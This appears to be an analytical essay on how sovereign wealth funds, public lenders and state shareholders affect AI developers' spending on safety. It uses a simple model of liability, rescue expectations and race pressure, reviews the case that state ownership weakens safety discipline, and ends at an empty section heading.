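# How state investment vehicles financing AI shape developers' safety incentives

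## State investors in AI and the forms their money takes

Governments have become large financiers of artificial intelligence, but nobody has settled whether state funding makes AI developers more careful about the harm their systems could do. A government might press for caution because, unlike a private fund, it answers to the citizens whom an accident would hurt. But it may also want its own country's company to win, or be ready to cover that company's losses, and either would tend to make the company less careful. Much depends on which public body provides the money and what powers it receives in exchange.

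A state investment vehicle is any publicly owned body that invests or lends. A developer is a company that trains advanced AI models, and compute means the chips and data centres it uses to train and run them.

### Four kinds of vehicle

A sovereign wealth fund invests a country's public savings, often from oil or trade surpluses, mainly for return. Qatar's QIA and Singapore's GIC both joined the $13 billion funding round in September 2025 for Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, according to IE University's survey *Sovereign Wealth Funds 2026* (2026). A public development bank lends or invests to meet a policy goal. France's Bpifrance, for example, backs the Paris developer Mistral AI. A state venture fund buys stakes in young companies, as Britain's Sovereign AI fund does with domestic start-ups. Sometimes a government holds the shares itself, as the United States did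 in 2025 when it took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel.

The names of these bodies are a poor guide to what they do. Britain's National Wealth Fund used to be the UK Infrastructure Bank, and it still acts as a lender in its largest commitment. By IE University's count, roughly 80% of the sovereign funds in the European Union exist to draw in private investment, fill gaps in the market, strengthen chosen industries or manage state assets, which is closer to a development bank's job than to saving for the future. Abu Dhabi's MGX is even harder to classify. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026) traces it to 2023, when the emirate decided in response to ChatGPT's launch that it needed a fund for AI alone. Mubadala, an older sovereign fund, and G42, a technology group with its own AI business, founded it. IE University ranks MGX among the sovereign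 funds but warns that its reported size of $50 billion is a target that includes outside capital and debt.

A fund's mandate matters more than its label. The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, notes that sovereign funds typically have two mandates at once, to earn a long-term return and to serve national economic or strategic aims. The balance between them varies widely. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) put about $199 billion into domestic projects in the four years to 2025, around 70% of its investments, partly to build up national champions, which are firms a government favours to represent the country in international competition. Any fund that seeks a return has reason to worry about an AI accident that would wreck the value of its shares, but if the fund is also promoting a national champion, a delayed product would set back its national aims as well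 as its returns.

### What each form of support buys

A public body can support a developer in several ways, each of which gives it different powers. The table shows the usual terms, but contracts vary, and a large investor can negotiate for more.

| Form of support | What the financier can see | What it can demand | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares with votes | Accounts; board papers if it has a seat | A say over directors and mergers; any vetoes it negotiated | Nothing already paid; it can sell, or stay out of the next round |
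| Shares without votes | Whatever the contract grants | Little beyond its contractual rights | The same |
| Loan | Regular financial reports; compliance with the loan's terms | Promises written into the loan | Instalments not yet paid; the whole loan if the borrower breaks its terms |
| Guarantee (a promise to repay a lender if the borrower cannot) | Often little, since the lender does the monitoring | Conditions set at the start | Usually nothing, once a bank has lent on the strength of it |
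| Compute in kind | How much the developer uses, sometimes for what | Rules of use; access for testing | Future access, at short notice if the contract allows |
| Purchase contract | The product, and any tests before acceptance | Specifications, including safety ones | Renewal, or the contract itself after a breach |

The forms differ most in what happens when the investor withdraws. A shareholder who withdraws sells to somebody else, and the developer keeps the cash it raised. The shareholder's displeasure still matters if the developer will soon need more money, as AI developers often have, but a developer with many other willing investors can do without that shareholder. Anthropic followed its September 2025 round with another in February 2026, which MGX co-led, and then with a $65 billion round in May, to which MGX also contributed (Hancock, 2026, *The Gulf states are betting big on AI*).

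A shareholder's position can also change after it invests. HUMAIN, an AI company that PIF backs, put $3 billion into a $20 billion round at the developer xAI in February 2026 and called itself a "significant" minority shareholder. Soon afterwards xAI merged with the rocket company SpaceX, and HUMAIN's holding became SpaceX shares. By June, Hancock wrote, SpaceX was heading for a listing at a valuation of $1.77 trillion. Any influence that HUMAIN's $3 billion had given it at xAI was smaller in a company of that size.

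Compute gives its provider more direct leverage, because a developer can't continue training without it. In Abu Dhabi, G42 is building a campus of up to 5 gigawatts with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank, at a cost of around $30 billion. The campus includes Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster. MGX, which G42 co-founded, is also an investor in OpenAI. The emirate is therefore tied to OpenAI through both its shares and the data centers where models will run. Although this compute is provided commercially rather than donated, either kind of provider can withdraw access, subject to its agreements.

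The clearest recent example of how the instruments combine is outside AI, at Sizewell C, a nuclear power station in the east of England with an estimated construction cost of £38 billion. The British energy department took 44.9% of the shares for £3.8 billion. The National Wealth Fund is lending up to £36.6 billion, and the export-credit arm of Bpifrance backs a further £5 billion facility. The British state is therefore both the largest shareholder and the main lender, through two different bodies. Its loan is nearly ten times the size of its equity, so its ownership share alone leaves out most of its financial involvement.

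### How much money

State-owned investors put $66 billion into AI and digitalisation in 2025, according to the data firm Global SWF. Gulf News' *Sovereign wealth funds pour $66 billion into AI* reported the count, which is the most widely cited figure for this investment. Mubadala led with $12.9 billion. Most of the $66 billion did not go to AI developers, and some of it did not come from the four kinds of vehicle described above.

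Global SWF tracks public pension funds and central banks as well as sovereign wealth funds, according to The Standard's *US draws bulk of state owned investment in 2025*. State-owned investors spent $278 billion in 562 deals across all industries in 2025, according to Global SWF's *2026 Annual Report* (2026). Sovereign wealth funds accounted for $179.3 billion, according to The Standard. Roughly a third of the total therefore came from other state-owned investors, much of it from Canadian pension funds that invest on behalf of retired teachers and civil servants.

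The $66 billion also includes "digitalisation", which makes it an even looser measure of investment in AI. Global SWF's own report puts state-owned investors' spending on AI at $21 billion over six years. If the firm means the same thing by "AI" in both places, AI accounted for at most a third of the $66 billion, even if none of the $21 billion was invested before 2025, which is implausible. Times Kuwait's *Kuwait invests $9bn in AI and digital sectors* gives the other part of the split as $107.6 billion for digital infrastructure, such as data centres. On those numbers, about one dollar in six went to AI itself. *Concentration and Convergence* (2026), from the sovereign funds' own association, IFSWF, stresses that AI's growth depends on data centres, semiconductors, power stations and energy networks. But a data centre may also host a bank's records, and owning one gives an investor no vote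 on when a model is ready for release.

Figures for individual funds also need care. Gulf News reports that the Kuwait Investment Authority made $6 billion of digital investments in 2025 alone, while Times Kuwait, using the same Global SWF report, says the total covers five years.

IE University's survey gives a much larger total. It found 391 direct investments by sovereign wealth funds, worth $404 billion, between July 2024 and December 2025. The survey's editor told Libby George of Reuters that about a third of that was AI-related, which is some $135 billion. The difference from Global SWF's figure comes mostly from method. Where several investors share a deal, IE University generally records the size of the whole deal, because funds seldom disclose their own part. It counts all of Anthropic's $13 billion round, for example, although QIA and GIC supplied only some of it. The survey also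 excludes loans, such as the £36.6 billion for Sizewell C. The rounds it lists for companies that chiefly train models (Anthropic, OpenAI twice, xAI and Reflection AI) add up to about $34 billion, or a twelfth of the survey's total. Because that sum includes private investors' money, it is the best available upper limit on what sovereign funds put into the largest developers in that period.

The newest figure for 2026 covers only the Gulf, whose sovereign funds invested $29.26 billion in technology and digital infrastructure worldwide from January to October, according to Al-Anba's *29 26 مليار دولار استثمارات الخليج بالتكنولوجيا* (2026), published in Kuwait on 20 November. Global SWF's *2026 GSR Scoreboard* (2026) gives a half-year total for all state-owned investors of $143.6 billion in 366 deals across every industry, but does not list AI separately. Gulf funds invested $53.9 billion of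 that, with technology their most popular sector. Semafor's *Gulf sovereign funds on track for record year* (2026) noted that almost half of the Gulf money went to the United States, including rounds at Anthropic and xAI. In October Global SWF expected Gulf funds' investments to reach $136 billion by the end of the year, according to Martin's *Gulf SWFs on track for major investments despite war* (2026). If the pace Al-Anba reported continued, Gulf investment in technology of every kind would be about a quarter of that total.

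All these totals are poor measures of a state's influence over any one developer. The state's share of each company's funding would be a better measure, but it is rarely public. HUMAIN's $3 billion investment in xAI is one of the few cases where a share can be calculated, at 15% of the funding round.

### What safety costs, and who gains from it

Safety discipline is the extent to which an operator spends money, accepts delay or gives up a product to avoid harming others. At an AI developer, it includes testing a model before release to learn, for instance, whether it would help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. It also includes protecting the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The company may hold a model back for some months, release it only to selected customers or block some of its abilities. When something goes wrong, the company can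 report the incident to the authorities and other developers, or keep quiet.

Safety work takes the developer's money or time, but a good part of the benefit goes to people who never dealt with the company. Suppose criminals steal a model and use it to shut down a hospital's computers. The hospital pays for the repairs, and patients wait for their operations. Unless a court or a statute makes the developer pay for this harm, a manager who considers only the company's finances will spend too little on preventing it. Economists call such a loss an externality. Limited liability weakens the incentive further, because shareholders can lose no more than they invested. Past a certain size, a worse disaster costs them nothing extra, even if it does more harm to everyone else. Competition can also discourage safety work, since a developer with rivals close behind may permanently lose customers by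 spending another month on testing.

The gap is wider for some of these activities than for others. Stolen weights are a commercial disaster for their owner, so developers already have a reason to guard them, though perhaps not against the most capable thieves. They also have a commercial reason to do some testing, because customers tend to abandon a product that misleads them. Incident reports mostly help rivals and regulators and embarrass the company that files them, so a developer left to itself would probably neglect those first. Lawsuits, insurers and concern for reputation close part of the gap, and many people who work at these companies care about preventing harm for its own sake. How much of the gap remains is an empirical question, but a state investor could in principle narrow or widen it.

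### Ownership, terms and regulation

A state can own shares in a company, fund it on certain terms, or write and enforce the rules it must follow, and it can do any of these without the others. QIA owns part of Anthropic, but Qatar does not regulate Anthropic's work in the United States. A ministry could give a developer free compute, without taking shares, on condition that outside experts test the resulting model. This is conditional finance, meaning public money that the recipient may lose or must repay if it breaks stated terms. The United States both holds shares in Intel and makes the laws that bind it. This creates an owner-regulator conflict, since a strict rule can lower the value of the government's own shares.

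Even a single state can divide the roles of shareholder, lender and safety inspector among separate bodies. At Sizewell C, the energy department is the shareholder, the National Wealth Fund is the lender, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation does the inspections. Whether such a division protects anyone depends on who appoints the inspectors and whether they can safely displease the department.

The distinction matters because industries with a long record of state finance, such as power and telecommunications, seldom offer one of the three by itself. Suppose a state-owned power station has more accidents than its private neighbours. Its managers may have cut corners because no private owner stood to lose money, the treasury may have paid for the plant without asking for anything in return, or the inspector may have reported to the same minister as the plant's director. Nobody could tell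 from the accident record alone which of these was the cause, yet each needs a different remedy. Selling the state's shares would address the managers' incentives but would not make the inspector more independent.

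## How an investor changes what a developer spends on safety

A state that owns a developer's shares, lends it money and writes its rules can push the developer's safety spending up and down at the same time. A small model makes each effect easier to follow separately. Its numbers are round to keep the arithmetic simple and are not estimates for any real company.

### A model of safety spending

Suppose a developer is preparing to release a new system. If it takes no precautions, the system will cause a serious accident with probability p₀. Spending an amount s on testing, security and other precautions lowers that probability to

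p = p₀ · exp(−s/k)

where exp is the exponential function and k measures how expensive safety is. Each additional k of spending removes about 63% of the risk that remains, so the first precautions do the most good. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, an economic model of competing labs, likewise assumes that danger falls exponentially as safety knowledge accumulates.

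Precautions can also delay a release, which is costly if a rival might get there first. The model adds an extra cost of d for every dollar of safety spending, so that s dollars of precautions cost the firm (1 + d)s in all. Exposure, written E, is the part of the harm from an accident that the decision-maker expects to bear or cares about. The developer chooses s to minimise the cost of safety plus its expected loss from an accident:

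(1 + d)s + p·E

One more dollar of safety spending costs the firm 1 + d and reduces its expected loss by pE/k. It should stop spending when these are equal, which leaves a risk of

p* = (1 + d)k / E

Putting this risk back into the first equation gives the spending that achieves it, where ln is the natural logarithm:

s* = k · ln( p₀E / ((1 + d)k) )

If p₀E is smaller than (1 + d)k, even the first dollar costs more than it saves, and the developer spends nothing.

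Under this formula, the remaining risk a developer accepts is inversely proportional to its exposure, so a developer that bears half as much of the harm accepts twice the risk. The formula doesn't include how much money the developer has, so unconditional state funding won't change the safety budget of a firm that could already afford the precautions it wanted. To change that budget, state money has to alter the firm's exposure or the cost of delay, or come with conditions.

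Exposure itself depends on who pays after an accident and on what the owner cares about:

E = (1 − b)L + w(H − L)

Here H is the total harm, L is the part that courts can make the firm pay, and b is the chance that the state rescues the firm from that bill. The last term covers uncompensated harm to other people, which the owner weights by w. This weight is 0 for an owner interested only in money and 1 for an owner who counts a stranger's loss like its own.

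### The judgment-proof problem

In a disaster, the developer's loss, L, is usually smaller than the total harm, H, because a company can't pay out more than it has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyzed how this limit affects precautions. Somebody with assets of $30,000 has no more reason to avoid a $100,000 judgment than a $30,000 one, since either would take everything. Similarly, an electric utility with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, and spend too little on its safety. Shavell proved that under strict liability, where an injurer pays whether or not it was careless, those with very few assets take no care, and above that level care rises with assets.

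The problem is milder under a negligence rule, because taking due care removes the firm's liability entirely instead of only making an accident less likely. With the numbers in the next section, a firm would take due care once courts could make it pay about $37 billion, even though the accident would do $100 billion of harm.

A firm may also avoid liability for harm it could afford to pay for. *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, distinguishes injurers who can't pay from those who aren't held liable. L, the most a firm can expect to pay, accounts for both. A firm with $20 billion in assets and an even chance of losing in court has an L of $10 billion.

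Good evidence shows that the judgment-proof problem affects real companies. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) cites studies of environmental damage that found strong signs of it, including one in which compulsory insurance improved outcomes among drilling companies. Trout then asked whether AI developers could pay a $20 billion judgment, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, but many start-ups probably could not. His figures date from mid-2025 and are now too pessimistic for some start-ups, such as Anthropic, which has since raised far more than $20 billion. Even these firms might be unable to pay for a harm of several hundred billion dollars.

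In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, recommended mandatory insurance partly to overcome developers' inability to pay for such losses. A year later he had changed his mind about how much that inability matters, concluding that other distortions, such as the race for customers, were at least as important.

### A worked example

Suppose p₀ is 10% and k is $200 million, so that each further $139 million of safety spending halves the risk. An accident would do $100 billion of harm, of which the firm would pay $10 billion.

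| Case | Exposure | Safety spending | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rescue, no concern for others, no race | 10 | 0.32 | 2% |
| Even chance of rescue (b = 0.5) | 5 | 0.18 | 4% |
| Owner gives others' losses half weight (w = 0.5) | 55 | 0.66 | 0.36% |
| Race doubles the cost of precautions (d = 1) | 10 | 0.18 | 4% |
| Even chance of rescue, slight concern (b = 0.5, w = 0.05) | 9.5 | 0.31 | 2.1% |
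| Owner counts all harm (w = 1) | 100 | 0.78 | 0.2% |

The firm in the top row spends $320 million on precautions, which is 32% of the $1 billion it would expect to lose without them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002, under broad assumptions about information security, that the best level of spending never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. The exponential formula used here has the same limit, but as a share of the loss the firm itself expects to bear. If the firm spent another $460 million, as an owner who counted all the harm would want, the expected harm to everybody would fall by $1.8 billion, but the firm would save only $180 million of that.

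The risk doubles to 4% if the developer has an even chance of rescue, if a race doubles the cost of precautions, or if lenient courts halve L. These effects multiply. A developer that has an even chance of rescue and is in such a race would spend just $45 million on precautions and leave the risk at 8%, not far below the 10% it would run with none.

Concern for others can offset much of the added risk from an expected rescue, because the harm the firm doesn't have to pay for is so large. A weight of only 0.05 on that harm nearly cancels the effect of a 50% chance of rescue and brings the risk back to 2.1%. This firm would be about as safe as the private one in the top row, even though state ownership changed its incentives in two opposing ways. Similar accident records are therefore weak evidence that ownership has no effect.

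The balance depends on the kind of accident. Where courts already make a firm pay for nearly all the harm it does, H − L is small, so a public-spirited owner adds little to the firm's exposure, while the prospect of rescue still reduces it a lot. When a disaster does far more harm than the firm could pay for, even an owner's slight concern for the public can outweigh the effect of a likely rescue. If the model is right, state ownership should look worst for ordinary, compensable accidents and best for rare, very large ones.

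### Where state money enters

Most claims about state finance and safety amount to a claim about one term in the model.

| Claimed effect of state money | Change in the model | Effect on risk |
|---|---|---|
| The state will rescue the firm after an accident | b rises | Higher |
| Officials go easy on a firm the state has backed | L falls | Higher |
| The state cares about the citizens an accident would hurt | w rises | Lower |
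| Patient money lets the firm wait | d falls | Lower |
| The state wants its firm to beat foreign rivals | d rises | Higher |
| The funding terms require precautions | A minimum for s, with a penalty | Lower, if the state enforces it |

Trout points out that, besides bailing out a firm, the state might pay its victims, provide emergency services, or offer the firm cheap loans and contracts afterwards. He looked briefly at the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and found little help of this kind, and he expects that an AI disaster might bring a regulatory backlash instead. State help also weakens the incentive to be careful only if it benefits the people who set the safety budget. If the state pays the victims but wipes out the shareholders and dismisses the managers, both groups still have a reason to be careful.

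A promise of rescue works like free insurance. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) found that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken care when they can't. A state that promises rescue without charging a premium or inspecting the firm provides the kind of insurance most likely to weaken care. But if the state also owns the firm and counts the cost of rescue as its own loss, b overstates the damage, because the rescue only moves money from one public account to another.

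Supporters of public ownership rely most on a state owner's concern for citizens and on an argument by the economists Hart, Shleifer and Vishny that private owners gain more from cutting quality. But concern for citizens affects a developer's safety spending only if its managers act on it. Suppose a fund that counts all harm to others in full holds 5% of a developer, and the managers weigh their owners by the size of their stakes. The firm's w, the weight it gives to harm to others, is then 0.05, which lowers the risk from 2% to 1.4%. A foreign fund that cares only about its own citizens would add less to w, because most of the victims may live elsewhere.

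State money can make delay more or less costly for a developer. A start-up that will run out of cash unless it releases a product soon has more to fear from slow sales than from a rare accident. Trout describes a model by the economists Evans and Gilpatric in which such firms take less care than their limited assets alone would imply, and he notes that financially distressed firms do have less safe products or more workplace injuries. Patient investors relieve that pressure. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms choosing how fast to develop a dangerous technology, and likewise finds that firms are more likely to slow down if they discount the future less. A firm's expectation that the state will cover its losses, known as a soft budget constraint, may therefore improve safety if the state covers commercial losses but harm it if the state covers the cost of accidents.

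National rivalry gives developers a stronger reason to avoid delay. In Gan's model of three racing labs, a lab would accept a month's delay on its own only if the delay improved safety 33 times as much as it would need to if all the labs slowed down together. Most of that gap comes from the contest for a commercial prize. However, Gan chose the strength of the contest to make the labs race at a set speed, so the multiple shows how strong the pressure would have to be to explain such a race, not how strong it is. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support for the mechanism. Its participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, and the unsafe choices came from those who were behind. A government that tells its developer it is losing to a foreign competitor could have the same effect.

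Delay also depends on what the developer gives up. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, starts with a lab that uses 50% of its compute for making models more capable, 45% for serving customers and 5% for safety research. Moving compute to safety from capability research delays releases, but moving it from serving customers does not. A state could avoid both the delay and the reduced capacity to serve customers by supplying additional compute for safety work alone. If it paid half the cost of precautions this way, the developer in the example would halve its remaining risk to 1%.

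### What a lender's condition must threaten

A lender can require a developer to spend more on safety without changing how much the developer wants to spend. Suppose a public development bank sets a minimum of $780 million, the amount that an owner who counted all the harm would choose. Without the minimum, the developer spends $320 million and expects to lose another $200 million from accidents, for a total cost of $520 million. With the minimum, its expected accident loss falls to $20 million, but its total cost rises by $280 million to $800 million.

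The firm will comply only if the expected penalty for breaking the condition is at least $280 million. If the bank has a 25% chance of detecting a breach, the penalty must be at least $280 million divided by 0.25, or $1.12 billion. If the bank were certain to detect a breach, a $280 million penalty would be enough.

A penalty of $1.12 billion is large for a lender to impose, because a borrower that loses a public loan can often borrow elsewhere and lose only the difference in terms. A $10 billion loan at one percentage point below the market rate saves the borrower $100 million a year, so losing the loan would take more than eleven years to cost the borrower $1.12 billion. Withdrawing scarce compute could cost a developer that much far sooner.

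Conditions are also harder to enforce when they would help most. If a race has doubled the cost of precautions, the minimum penalty needed to enforce them rises to about $3.3 billion. A 50% chance of rescue alone raises it to about $1.6 billion, and a state that would rescue the firm may not be willing to punish it. Some countries make lenders liable for a borrower's pollution, which gives lenders their own reason to check on the borrower.

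A firm under pressure might meet the bank's minimum for safety spending by relabelling work it was going to do anyway as safety research. As Gan notes, outsiders can measure how much compute a developer uses more easily than they can tell safety research from capability research, and some research is both. A condition that requires a specific test result or an outside inspection would be harder to evade.

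### What the model leaves out

State money for one AI developer also changes what its competitors do. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. It finds that a very large subsidy to one developer can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wants, because competitors can no longer keep up and the favoured firm is free to concentrate on safety. A moderate subsidy can make a disaster more likely if more capable systems are harder to make safe. Even subsidising the more cautious firm can increase the risk if its rival responds by putting less into safety. These are numerical results for many sets of assumptions, not general proofs, and the one about very large subsidies assumes that a developer gains nothing from better performance beyond winning. Still, they suggest that supporting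 a careful developer does not always improve safety. State funds have mostly been far from giving one firm an unbeatable lead, and MGX, for example, has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

Competitors can also cancel part of a safety improvement by moving faster. When Gan made safety research more productive for every lab in his model, the labs sped up and lost 26–34% of the gain. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a more extreme case, in which a catastrophe that would hit every developer equally does not affect each one's decision to wait or deploy, however large it is. Raising a developer's exposure would then not change its decision. This result holds only if waiting leaves the shared risk unchanged. In Gan's model, each lab adds its own part of the danger, so a larger loss still gives it a reason to slow down.

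Nobody knows p₀ or k for an advanced AI system, and a mistake about either can matter more than the incentives. If a developer in the example believed the initial risk was 2% when it was actually 10%, it would spend nothing on precautions, and the risk would stay at 10%. Greater liability wouldn't necessarily correct this. Trout suspects that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave much the same if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. In the model, doubling L from $10 billion to $20 billion normally halves the risk, but it changes nothing if managers think an accident is less than 1% likely. An investor that shares the managers' optimism won't correct their mistake, whatever weight it gives to the public.

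Courts could also do little to compensate the victims of an accident that killed a large part of the population, and H would have no obvious price. An alternative is to estimate what people would pay beforehand to reduce the danger. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per head. In most of the scenarios he considers, this justifies spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk from AI, even with no value placed on future generations. Liability gives a developer little reason to spend on that scale, because the company would not survive the accident to pay damages.

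## The case that state ownership weakens safety discipline

The view that state ownership makes companies less careful is much older than AI, but it became a political issue in the United States in 2026. By then, the federal government had acquired stakes in more than 20 companies, according to *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety* (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026), a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute. President Trump wanted shares in the leading AI developers too, which Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) attributed to "a dealmaker's eye for profit". Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time tax that would take half the stock of the largest AI companies.

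Critics of state ownership make four arguments. A government that profits from a company may police it less strictly, and the company may worry less about accidents if it expects the state to rescue it. The government may also rush the company's work because it wants the company to beat foreign rivals, or use its shares for political ends.

### Policing a company the state profits from

Suppose a regulator has to decide whether to hold back a model after a worrying test. If the government owns shares in the developer, a delay lowers the value of a public asset and embarrasses officials who called it a good investment. Huddleston and DeHaven fear that regulators will be slow to enforce rules that would lower the value of a company the government has invested in. They also expect government buyers to favour such a company. This matters for safety because cancelling a contract is one of the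 quickest penalties a government can impose.

Companies may even seek this leniency. In the Tech Policy Press essay *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) warned that AI companies could use public ownership to "purchase political indulgence". Giving the government a small equity stake might cost a highly valued developer less than punitive regulation, an antitrust case or a forced break-up. In return, the government might investigate the developer less aggressively or be more lenient on product liability.

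Kalash nevertheless supports limited public stakes. He wants the shares to carry few or no voting rights and to be held by a public fund separate from any ministry that regulates or buys AI. The company would get no exemption from liability or safety rules.

Small stakes also give the government only a weak financial motive for leniency. A rule that takes $1 billion off a developer's value costs a 5% shareholder $50 million. US corporation tax already takes 21% of a company's taxable profits, and a 5% stake would add a claim on about four more cents of each dollar. If a share of the profits made regulators lenient, the tax would already cause most of that leniency. But a share price is public and can fall on the day a regulator acts, while few people notice a small loss of tax revenue. The financial motive would also be much stronger with a 50% stake, as Sanders proposed.

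### Can the government regulate itself?

Regulation is harder when the state runs an organisation than when it merely holds some of the shares. Wilson and Rachal (1977), in *Can the government regulate itself?*, examined cases where one government agency has to change the behaviour of another. They described four obstacles:

- The regulator often can't cut off the money. Washington can threaten to withhold Medicare payments from a private hospital, but Congress funds the Veterans Administration's hospitals separately.
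- A public body can defend a violation by pointing to another public goal. The Boston Housing Authority had an abysmal record on housing codes, and it answered that it had to keep rents low.
- One agency has no control over another's budget, staff or structure. It can cancel a private company's contract or take the company to court.
- Public bodies have allies elsewhere in government, and the separation of powers makes it difficult for courts to settle disputes between them.

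Wilson and Rachal concluded that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible". Anyone who wants stricter regulation might therefore have to leave day-to-day management in private hands, which would weaken the safety argument for public ownership.

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) explains why the usual penalties also have less effect on public agencies. A fine on a public agency falls on the same public that the regulator is supposed to protect. The regulator also can't credibly threaten closure, since the Environmental Protection Agency could hardly shut down the US Navy. Managers of public agencies must also win political support for the money that compliance requires, whereas a private firm can often pass the cost to its customers. The paper's data on compliance with American environmental law support the theory.

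Wilson and Rachal conceded that they had not done the empirical work needed to prove their claim. Koppell (1998), in *Differentiating Regulation of Public and Private Institutions*, pointed out that their examples were all public bodies and so could not show that private ones were easier to regulate. Regulators of private companies also have to balance competing goals, as the Federal Aviation Administration did when it had to both oversee airline safety and promote the industry. And private companies lobby, often with more money and fewer restrictions than a public agency.

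Koppell then compared published case studies of eight public and eight private organisations. Courts played an active part in four of the public cases and two of the private ones. This is the opposite of what Wilson and Rachal's argument would suggest, but the difference is too small to be conclusive.

Most of the four obstacles would be absent if the government held a small stake in a developer like OpenAI. The company could still lose contracts, face lawsuits or go bankrupt. The argument applies much better to a laboratory that a ministry owns outright and depends on for a public service.

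### The soft budget constraint

The Hungarian economist János Kornai began developing the theory of rescue in 1976. A firm with a hard budget constraint can't spend more than it earns for long, so its managers have to watch prices and avoid waste. *The Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, 1986) describes what happens when another institution, typically a "paternalistic State", will cover the excess through subsidies, tax exemptions, cheap credit or an outright bailout. The more likely managers think this help is, the softer the constraint becomes. They then respond less to prices, and the firm becomes less efficient.

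Kornai (2014) wrote in *The soft budget constraint*, an introduction to his collected work on the subject, that this problem develops once firms come to expect rescue, so a single bailout isn't enough to cause it. He also rejected the idea that it affects only loss-making socialist firms.

State ownership can strengthen the expectation of a rescue by giving officials their own reasons to keep paying. *Soft Budget Constraints and State Capitalism* describes how bureaucrats who supervise a failing state-owned firm prefer to keep it afloat and gamble on a recovery, because privatising it would force them to recognise the loss and admit their own failure. A government may therefore find it hard to keep a promise never to rescue a company once its own officials have invested in that company.

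### From financial losses to accident losses

Kornai's theory also applies to accidents, because they cost a company money in compensation, repairs and lost business. Managers who expect the state to cover most of these costs have less reason to spend on prevention. Kornai's probability of outside help corresponds to b in the model of safety spending. In the worked example, a developer with no chance of rescue spends $320 million on precautions. Its spending falls as rescue becomes more likely, and reaches zero once the chance is 80%.

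Trout calls the resulting neglect "charity hazard" and gives two conditions for it to arise in frontier AI. A catastrophe must be large enough to provoke an emergency response, and the government must consider the industry too important to the economy or national security to let it fail. He thinks the first condition holds until researchers can rule out more of the catastrophes that experts warn about.

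The analogy with financial losses is imperfect, though. A firm that overspends every year learns from experience whether the state will pay, whereas AI developers have to guess from politicians' statements and how the state has treated other industries. Charity hazard should also be weaker if managers expect an accident to bring the regulatory backlash that Trout thinks possible.

A supervising official who would gamble on a failing firm's recovery might also dismiss a near miss as a minor fault, because a serious investigation would call the original investment into question. This is an inference from the theory of state capitalism, which concerns financial failure, not safety.

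The best reply to the rescue argument is that private companies expect help too. In November 2025, when the US government held no shares in OpenAI, the company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, expected a federal "backstop" for financing its data centres, Gizmodo reported. In a podcast released the same day, chief executive Sam Altman predicted that the government would end up as "the insurer of last resort". Altman soon denied wanting any guarantee for the data centres, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn't Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025). "If we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail," he wrote, as quoted by PC Gamer. These remarks were about finance and economic disruption more than accidents, but they show that a developer's leaders can imagine the state backing the industry without owning any of it.

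American nuclear power has had a formal arrangement of this kind for decades. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes the three layers of cover under the Price-Anderson Act. Commercial insurers pay roughly the first $500 million of losses from a nuclear accident, the industry collectively pays about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. The scheme protects private owners and has earned the government modest net revenue.

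A government could also charge for its protection. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposed a compulsory scheme in which developers would pay fees based on experts' estimates of their risk. If a developer's fee fell by as much as its precautions reduced the expected loss, it would have the same incentive to be careful as if it had to pay for the loss itself. A state can protect a company for free whether or not it owns shares, so ownership further weakens that incentive only if it makes rescue more likely than the company's importance already did.

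### Hurrying a national champion

Governments also want domestic AI companies for strategic reasons. Kalash observes that no serious state wants its economy, defence and public services to depend entirely on private or foreign AI infrastructure. A government that buys into a developer for this reason may see each month of safety testing as a month lost to a foreign rival, and as a shareholder it can press managers directly to release sooner.

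Some opponents of state ownership expect it to make companies slower. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in 2026 that government ownership of transformative technology companies "reliably produces stagnation, cronyism, and competitive decline". It wrote that AI developers need to move fast and tolerate risk, and that state ownership suppresses both. Its examples include Deutsche Telekom and the aircraft maker Airbus. In 2006, Airbus's A380 airliner fell more than two years behind schedule, which initially cost its parent company $7 billion. R Street blames the political structure that the owner governments imposed. France and Germany then fought over whose workers would lose their jobs.

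A slower pace wouldn't necessarily make a company more careful, though some supporters of public ownership might welcome it if R Street is right. R Street gives no indication that Airbus spent the extra two years on safety. A government could also slow a company to protect jobs yet rush the release of a strategically important product.

A government can favour a national champion without owning shares in it, through contracts, access to chips or lighter rules. Huddleston and DeHaven, who oppose state shareholding, note that American policymakers often describe AI as a race with China. Selling the government's shares would not end that rivalry. Broad ownership might even weaken the race at home, since a government that owned half of every large American developer would gain little when one of them beat another, though it would still want them to beat foreign companies.

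### Steering a company toward political ends

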